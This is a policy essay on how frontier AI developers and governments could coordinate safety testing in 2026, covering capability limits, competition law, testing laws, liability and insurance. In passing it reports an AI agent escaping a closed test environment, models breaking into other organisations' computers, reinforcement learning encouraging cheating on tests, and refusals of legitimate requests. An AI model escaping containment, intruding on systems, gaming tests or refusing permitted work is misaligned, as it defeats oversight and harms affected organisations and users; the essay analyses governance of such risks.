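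In November 2025, well before OpenAI's troubles in 2026, its *AI progress and recommendations* proposed that frontier developers agree on safety principles and share safety research. A year later, Pachocki suggested a number on which they could base an agreement. Each developer would adopt "common limits" on its models and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on the company's behalf in *People must remain in control of the future*.

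Their preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it assigned to the piece that did come next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. For a fair comparison, developers would have to measure it on the same text, divided into pieces in the same way.

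Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported that Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures because he thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss over time and offered to work on shared measures. One company disclosed something valuable and its main rival soon did the same, which is how Askell and colleagues expected trust to grow.

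Kaplan doubted that loss would work as a limit. Developers measure it after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code. Loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. A limit based on it would also be easy to game and would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could lead to more cheating on tests.

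The proposal would lengthen testing mainly for a model near a limit, because its developer would have to show that the safeguards were good enough before going further. It would probably raise spending on monitoring, since OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It doesn't give outside testers any new access. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Developers therefore have the start of a common standard, but each of them could abandon it without penalty.

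Altman and Brockman want shared rules mainly because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. For the same reason, American developers will be reluctant to pause at the limits if Chinese developers don't accept them. Open-weight models would at least be easier to check, since anyone could measure the perplexity of a model whose pretrained version was public. But anyone could also train that model further with reinforcement learning, which would make it more capable without breaching the limit.

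### Competition law

Competitors that agree to delay their products may be breaking the law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition. An agreement to hold back every new model for a month could look like a cartel, since customers would wait longer for new models and might pay more for old ones.

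Alaga and Schuett warned that American courts may refuse to weigh the public benefits of a scheme that restricts competition. The US Supreme Court refused to do so in a 1978 case about a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court held that this could not justify the ban.

The obstacle is smaller for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Askell and colleagues pointed out that companies can agree not to compete on safety while still competing on research. Sharing a test or publishing a method leaves each company free to choose its launch date. A joint promise to wait for 20 business days of testing is harder to classify because it both sets a safety standard and delays products.

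To reduce the risk, Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers could make their commitments separately, without discussing them, and have an independent auditor pass on news of a failed test. They also advised developers against sharing commercially sensitive information, setting prices or output, and retaliating against companies that stay out. Pachocki's proposal, in which each company adopts the limits for itself, resembles this approach.

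These precautions also remove much of what would make companies keep an agreement. Separate promises carry no contractual penalty, and a member that can't retaliate has few ways to punish a company that cheats. A company can also rewrite a promise it made alone, as Anthropic did with its framework in February 2026. In the worked example, these precautions would be like cutting the fine to zero, and no amount of trust would then be enough to sustain an agreement.

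Governments could remove the obstacle by granting an exemption, as they have in other industries for matters of public importance. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, but accepts that some of this is "legally challenging" and needs government support. An American exemption would not apply in Europe, so developers that sell in both places would need to satisfy both sets of authorities. The exemption could be narrow, allowing a common minimum testing period, for example, while still banning discussion of prices.

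### Who writes the rules

Even a lawful agreement might mainly serve the companies that wrote it. The leading developers know which tests their models pass and which safeguards they can already afford, so they could choose standards that cost them little but would ruin a smaller competitor. OpenAI itself says competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and an agreement among the leading companies could weaken both benefits.

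The 2026 proposals give some grounds for this suspicion. They came from the heads of companies that would have to follow the rules, and the choice of measure would favor some companies over others. A limit on pretraining loss would most constrain a company that was strongest in pretraining, and least constrain one that got its results from reinforcement learning. That doesn't mean anyone chose a measure for selfish reasons. OpenAI published figures that could help its rivals, and Kaplan, who works for one of those rivals, publicly described the measure's faults within days.

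One response is to have an auditor set the rules instead of the companies. In the mutual-auditor version of coordinated pausing, developers contribute ideas, but the auditor designs and updates the tests. Developers may not trust anyone with that much power, however, when one failed test could cost them billions of dollars. A less drastic protection would be to publish the reasons for each rule and give smaller developers and outside researchers a formal say in it.

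Another reply is that these schemes mostly concern frontier models, so a small developer well behind the leaders would hardly be affected. The developers most at risk are those just behind the leaders. They would soon reach the same limits and have to prove, with less money and fewer staff, that their safeguards worked. The leaders could reduce that disadvantage by sharing their safety tests and monitoring methods, which is much easier under competition law than agreeing on when to launch.

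## What laws and government testing can change

A law can bind developers that would refuse to join a voluntary agreement, and it can make rivals wait without exposing them to a charge of collusion. If a company cuts a safety test short because its competitors won't wait, a law that makes them all wait removes that reason for cutting it short.

### How a common rule would work

If every frontier developer had to allow 20 business days (about four weeks) of testing between finishing a model and releasing it, none would fall behind another because of the delay. The delay also wouldn't build up across models, since a developer can train its next model while testers examine the current one. A company's four-month lead over a foreign rival that ignored the rule would shrink to about three months and stay there.

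This works only if the rule affects every developer equally in practice, which depends on six details.

- The rule has to cover every serious competitor, because an exempt one could launch while the others waited.
- It needs a minimum testing time. A maximum isn't enough, since a developer that gave testers three days would still beat one that gave them thirty.
- It has to specify what testers can see. Otherwise a developer could spend the 20 days showing them a version that refuses every dangerous request.
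- Someone other than the developer should choose the tester, or at least limit the choice. A company that chooses freely has a reason to hire the most lenient one.
- Developers have to publish enough for rivals and the public to know that the tests took place.
- An official or a court needs the power to block a release, or a developer could complete the tests, ignore the results and launch on schedule.

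The table compares four sets of rules on these points. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027, and the federal order sets up a voluntary scheme.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that offer the most capable models in the EU, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Similar to California | Developers that volunteer a model whose hacking ability passes a secret threshold |
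| Minimum testing time | None in the Act; the voluntary Code suggests at least 20 business days | None | None | None; the government gets up to 30 days |
| Access for testers | "Appropriate" access under the Code | Not specified | Not specified | Left to an unpublished framework |
| Who chooses the tester | The developer | The developer, which may use none | The developer, which may use none | The government does the testing |
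| Publication | Reports to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries in some cases | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar to California | None required |
| Power to block a release | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model | None | None | None |

None of the four sets a binding minimum time, which is the detail that matters most to the argument for a common rule.

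The EU's rules go furthest. The AI Act requires developers that offer the most capable models in the EU to evaluate them, wherever the developers are based. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. But the 20 business days appear only in the Code of Practice, and a developer that hasn't signed the Code can show that it complies with the Act in another way. The Code is also vague about access. As Charnock and colleagues pointed out, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the Code doesn't describe what a tester would receive under each. Two developers could therefore give the same tester very different access and both argue that they had complied.

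The state laws mostly require disclosure. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must report how it assessed the model for catastrophic risk and how much it used outside evaluators. A developer that used none can say so and still comply. The RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Illinois has a related law, SB 315.

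### Voluntary testing in the United States

Until 2026, CAISI, the federal government's testing body, had announced testing agreements with only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the first two agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI can test the companies' models before and after release and do related research. The government described the two older agreements as memoranda of understanding, which seldom carry legal penalties. A developer that withheld a model would probably lose little except the government's goodwill.

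On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before giving them to other "trusted partners". Those partners receive the models early so that they can protect critical infrastructure, and the public release may come later still. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified measure of hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval.

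The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90 days as mandatory testing, but BGR does not list a change from mandatory to voluntary among the notable differences between the two versions. Whether or not testing was mandatory, 14, 30 and 90 days were all limits on how long the government could have a model, so a developer could have offered less time under any of them.

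Officials finished the framework by their deadline in early August, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that they would not disclose its contents. Public details come from people familiar with the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This avoids testing an early checkpoint that differs from the released version. The government would reportedly keep each model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit access by the company's own staff.

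If that last detail is accurate, the framework would restrict internal deployment during the review, which few other rules do. It would also put volunteers at a disadvantage, because a company that took part could lose most of the use of its best model for up to 30 days, while a rival that stayed out could keep using its own to write code and do research. A compulsory rule would restrict both companies.

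Six companies made a broader promise on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control at each company that trains frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release.
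2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The internal team and the board committee address a real weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers (noted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the accord, a board committee should hear such warnings even if executives dismiss them.

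A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Its coverage is wide for a voluntary document and includes xAI, which had stayed out of that summer's petition on pacing. But the reported terms include no minimum testing time, and each company can apparently choose its own auditor.

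### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt to require outside testing is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July. It would require more of larger developers. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to publish a report by the time they release it. A "large" developer would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework.

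A "very large" developer, meaning one that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). IVOs would be private bodies licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. The nonprofit Fathom developed and promotes this model of oversight. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, while the annual auditor would only check whether the company had kept to its own policy. The IVO could ask for unredacted records and for access to staff and systems, and its reports would have to describe any important limits on what it saw. Its work would cover the developer's internal use of models as well as public releases.

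The developer would choose its IVO from the licensed organisations, so it would still have a reason to look for a lenient one. The bill counters this by making an IVO lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had found the weakness, recommended an adequate remedy and seen the developer fail to carry it out. A lenient IVO would therefore risk its whole business. But this depends on someone discovering the failure later, and on the official being willing to close one of what may be only a few licensed organisations.

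According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for most other violations.

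These fines deter larger companies less. A developer that had just entered the top category, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, would take in about $4.6 million a day and lose more than a fifth of that to a $1 million daily fine. A company ten times as large would lose about 2%, which it might be willing to pay for a few days' lead.

Some developers' policies measure a model's danger against what rivals have already released. The bill also addresses this problem, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find elsewhere unless the other source is another AI model. So a developer could not easily argue that its model was harmless because a careless competitor's model gave the same instructions.

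The bill does not require a minimum test before each launch. An IVO would have to report at least every six months, but OpenAI had four launches between 9 July and 17 November 2026. One report could cover all four, and OpenAI would not have had to wait for it before launching. The Commerce official would have to write minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a minimum testing time, but the companies would presumably lobby over it.

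### What the developers have proposed

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for federal law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's accompanying framework proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping". These proposals would have met two conditions that existing American rules don't: developers wouldn't choose their own testers, and the government could block a release.

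OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to test each covered model before release. But Khan (2026) pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a model and that a developer could launch if CAISI missed a deadline. CAISI's staffing would therefore limit how effective the rule could be. A developer would benefit most if CAISI were slow, because the developer could then launch legally before testing was finished.

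Anthropic's position then appeared to weaken. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A federal judge would make the decision, according to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026).

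| Proposal | Who tests | When | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed private body that the developer hires | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review |
| Anthropic's October draft | A registered private evaluator that the developer may pay | Periodically | A federal judge |
| OpenAI's June plan | CAISI | Before release, up to a deadline | CAISI cannot |

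The draft angered safety advocates. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the June framework into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found this reply unsatisfactory, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

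The critics' strongest point is about who decides whether to restrict a model. The two bills define disaster similarly, as both require an imminent risk and use the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only through the Act's emergency orders. But the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order first and defend it afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. When a developer plans to launch in a few days, that difference could determine whether the public gets the model.

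In November, Amodei outlined a stricter law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. The first three concern how well developers test, while the last two would limit competition and so come closer to the common rule in the argument above. The last two would be much harder to write into law, and Cimino had said in October that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn the ideas on pacing into policy.

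OpenAI has also moved towards compulsory audits. In September, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

Support from developers has not yet produced a law. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, wanted a committee to debate and amend it in September and to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its introduction and referral to two committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI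 bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thought Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

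### Whether any rule has changed testing yet

The evidence that laws make a difference is strongest for the publication of safety reports. California's law probably makes it harder for a developer to publish a report weeks late, as Google and xAI did in 2025, but it doesn't affect the quality of the tests behind the report.

Government access has also widened. CAISI now has agreements with five developers, up from two. No law required the new agreements, but the threat of a rule may have helped, because the Commerce Department announced them a day after reports that the White House was considering tighter control of AI models. The companies also had other reasons to agree, such as wanting good relations with a government that buys their products.

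There is almost no sign that a rule has lengthened tests. If the EU's benchmark were changing practice, outside testers should have had more time with models released after the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. But the longest published window since then was about 15 weekdays, for SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra. This is weak evidence that the Code isn't lengthening tests, because developers can count their own staff's testing towards the total and the Commission had held its powers for only a few months. The developers' reports to the AI Office may contain better evidence. If the office published the average testing time each year, without naming companies, outsiders could see whether it was rising.

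Delays are also hard to trace to testing rules. The US government cleared GPT-5.6 in June 2026, 13 days before its launch, so the review was probably not the last thing delaying it. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its own framework. The clearest case of a law keeping a frontier model off the market came that summer, when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, which were unrelated to the quality of its tests. The suspension shows that a developer will give up weeks of sales when the law requires it. There is no comparable evidence for voluntary testing schemes.

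### Objections to compulsory testing

Testing rules may protect the largest companies from competition. Khan compared audits and evaluations before release to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. Whether a start-up can afford them depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill would affect only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is a reasonable answer, because a start-up that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an evaluator.

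High thresholds create the opposite problem. A developer that had spent $9 billion would need no IVO, even if its model were as dangerous as its larger rivals'. If an IVO's requirements delayed those rivals, the smaller company would gain time on them. A threshold based on what a model can do would be fairer, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the rule applied.

The secret federal framework may be worse for small developers than an open law would be, because they can plan for a rule they can read, even if it is expensive to follow. Officials presented the framework to only a handful of companies, Nolan reported, and neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. Some open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved".

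Strict rules might also lead a developer to launch elsewhere first. A company can't avoid a law that applies to sales, as the EU's does, by moving its headquarters, but it can release a model in America first and in Europe a month later. European customers would then wait while the race continued at the same speed. A testing rule therefore relieves the most competitive pressure when it covers the markets that developers most want to reach first. The United States is probably one of those markets for the leading companies, and it has the weakest testing requirements of any large market.

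Developers may also comply with the law without testing any better. Khan noted that an annual audit of a company's compliance with its own framework would not check whether its reports were complete or its redactions justified. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, criticised the executive order for letting companies release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. He also objected that the order didn't explain what the government would do if it found a threat. The best protection is to make the tester accountable for the quality of the safeguards, as the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules try to do. Even then, an IVO could run a long list of easy tests if nobody with technical knowledge reviewed its methods.

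Slow lawmaking is a more serious difficulty. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, officials would have about six months to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. Compulsory verification might not begin until the second half of 2028. The bill would also let officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover them until Congress changed it.

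Khan warned of a related danger in OpenAI's plan, which would replace state laws with a federal one. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and developing them could take years. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, developers would face neither state nor federal rules in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act could create the same gap, since it would bar states from imposing new duties on testing and transparency. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal system was working. In its June framework, Anthropic similarly argued that federal law should replace state law only if it was at least as strict.

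A government agency would also be short of time. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models at least seven times in the fifteen weeks from 9 June to 22 September 2026. Testing for 20 business days per launch would have taken one team 140 days, and the period had about 75 working days, so these two companies alone would have kept almost two teams busy. If the agency had too few teams, developers would have to launch in the order it tested their models, and they would compete for places in the queue. This seems manageable, since Khan counted only about five frontier developers and thought that a government-run system might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

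Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that governments also want to win the race. The executive order opens by refusing to "stifle" innovation and promising to see the best technology "deployed rapidly". The length of government access fell from 90 days to 30 between drafts. CAISI lost a new director, a former Anthropic employee, after four days. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models need attention. The government also expects to use those models for its own cyber defence, so it has a reason to finish testing them quickly.

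Government testing still has some value, because officials would also suffer if a model they had approved attacked a power grid. But there is reason to separate the testers from the agencies that want the product. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's leading Democratic sponsor, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, feared that the administration was creating a de facto licensing system behind closed doors. They want different amounts of regulation, but published criteria and a right of appeal would partly address both complaints.

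### Developers outside any one law

A national law is much less effective if the strongest competitor is abroad. The American framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, including those of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan described as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. The FRONTIER Act is broader on paper, since it covers foreign commerce and makes no exception for open weights. But its duties fall on the company that trained a model, so an American firm that only hosted a Chinese model would have none. Officials would also struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no American business.

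How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. A fixed four-week testing period shortens a leading developer's lead by four weeks, once. That is tolerable if the nearest rival outside the law is several months behind, but very damaging if it is only a few weeks behind. Under speed limits of the kind Amodei proposes, a foreign rival would gain ground for as long as the limits lasted. He therefore wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The two governments have made a small start by planning a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which he welcomed. One country could learn through the hotline that the other's model had failed, but the hotline wouldn't require anyone to test a model before release.

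The UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a wider agreement on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Andy Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is a sensible forum because it includes the United States, China and the EU, where almost all frontier developers are based. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

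If the compact set out only principles, each government could decide for itself what an independent check involves. A country that wanted its companies to move faster could accept a two-day review, and the others would be under pressure to shorten theirs, much as developers are now. To prevent this, the compact would need at least a common testing time and a minimum level of access for testers. Governments could start with the EU's 20 business days, which several leading developers have already accepted by signing the Code. They could also recognise one another's tests, so that a developer that had passed in London didn't have to repeat the whole process in Washington. Companies would then have a commercial reason to support the compact, because one thorough test would open several markets.

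## Whether liability, insurers, customers and investors can push for better testing

Congress may take years to require outside testing, but victims can already sue a developer, insurers can refuse to cover it, customers can go elsewhere, and investors can sell its shares. Any of these groups could make weak testing expensive for the developer, provided they can tell that the testing is weak.

### What four weeks of testing are worth to a developer

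An example with invented numbers shows when such pressure would work. Suppose a four-week delay for testing costs a developer $100 million, and the testing cuts the chance of a $20 billion harm by one percentage point. The expected harm avoided is 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million, so the delay is worthwhile for everyone taken together. If the developer expects to bear a share s of the harm, it gains from the testing only if

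s × $200 million > $100 million,

which means that s must be more than half.

Competition raises the share of the harm that a developer must expect to bear before liability gives it a reason to delay a launch for testing. If a rival launches during the delay and the cost rises to $160 million, that share must be more than 80%. If rivals have to wait too and the cost falls to $20 million, anything over 10% is enough. Liability therefore works better alongside a common rule on testing time.

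The table keeps the cost of delay at $100 million and varies what the developer would pay after an accident. The 42% in the third row is the 60% chance that victims can trace the harm to the model multiplied by the 70% chance that they then win.

| The developer's position | Its expected saving from testing | Net result of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| It would pay for all the harm | $200 million | +$100 million |
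| It has only $8 billion to pay with | $80 million | −$20 million |
| Victims have a 42% chance of winning full damages | $84 million | −$16 million |
| An insurer pays everything above $1 billion, and the premium ignores testing | $10 million | −$90 million |
| The same insurance, but the premium falls by what testing saves the insurer | $200 million | +$100 million |

Insurance can thus weaken the incentive to test or restore it, depending on whether the insurer rewards good tests.

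### Putting the tests on trial

Under negligence law, a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. By a well-known American standard, from a 1947 case about a barge, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The developer in the example would therefore be negligent if it skipped the four weeks of testing. If it did the testing, it might owe nothing even if an accident happened, which gives it a further reason to test.

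Plaintiffs have already cited rushed testing in court. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google. However, the week of testing described by the Washington Post was for catastrophic risks. To win on this point, a family would have to show that longer testing would have found the fault that harmed their child.

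Courts also look at what other companies do. If every developer gives outside testers three days, a defendant can argue that three days is normal, so competition that shortens testing could also lower the legal standard. American judges don't have to accept this argument. In 1932 a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. A published benchmark, such as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, would give a plaintiff a better standard to cite than common practice.

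Strict liability makes a company pay for harm caused by a defective product, whether or not the company was careless. An EU directive adopted in 2024 requires member states to apply this rule to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, which could include its test records. A company can still escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so the outcome of a trial could depend on what the best available tests would have found.

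Lawsuits work best when victims can prove who harmed them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case in which authors could identify the books the company had copied. It would be much harder to show which of several chatbots gave a terrorist the crucial advice. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that developers are most likely to put off testing for harms to users' development, such as dependence on a chatbot, because these harms appear slowly and are hard to attribute. A system for reporting harm after release could provide some of the missing evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended such a system for other reasons in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

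Liability can also discourage testing, because a report that reveals a flaw may later help a plaintiff prove that the developer knew about it. Legal protection for honest testing would reduce this problem, but overly broad protection would excuse developers that found a danger and ignored it.

### Insurers that would rather not cover AI

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to ask for test results, charge careless developers more and refuse to cover the worst. In 2026, many insurers tried to avoid covering AI risks. Jergler (2026) reported in July, in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude them. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for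 AI*.

Other policies don't mention AI at all. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market with no clear standard, in which this omission could lead to disputed claims. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

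An insurance exclusion for AI mistakes gives a developer no direct reason to test, because it treats careful and careless companies alike. It may give one indirectly, since a business that has lost its cover could ask the developer for better evidence of safety, or for a promise to pay if the model causes a loss. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has made some uncapped promises of this kind, and that its insurance did not pay the whole of its copyright settlement.

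Allen (2026) argued in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurance can speed up the use of AI, and proposed government measures to build a proper insurance market. But insurers price a risk from past losses, and AI has caused no catastrophe they could use to calculate a premium. Insurers will probably find it easier to reward tests for common faults, which lead to regular claims, than tests for catastrophic faults.

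Insurance may not cover the largest harms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned in its share-sale documents that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company could pay for a good deal itself, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its funds at $131 billion, more than six times the harm in the worked example. But a pandemic could cost many times that, and a company already facing bankruptcy loses nothing more if the damage doubles.

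American nuclear operators each buy a fixed amount of private insurance, and together they share the cost of any larger accident, up to a legal limit. A similar arrangement among AI developers would give each of them a financial interest in how well its rivals test their systems.

### What customers ask for

A bank or hospital that wants to use a model can demand evidence that it is safe, and a large contract gives the developer a reason to provide that evidence. But customers care most about harm to themselves. A hospital will want to know how often a model recommends the wrong dose, while it gains little from a costly test of whether the model could help someone else make a pathogen.

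Customers also notice safeguards mainly when they get in the way. In September 2026 Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and about 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity for some users. The update may have made the safeguards more accurate without reducing safety. But while customers can easily count refusals, checking that the safeguards still stop an expert attacker takes skilled red-teamers. That week OpenAI instead risked putting off customers by warning that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

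Governments could ask for more testing than other customers, since they are responsible for the public as well as for their own offices. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide people's benefits, before using it. Those tests cover the agency's own use of a system, so they don't require the developer to look for abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

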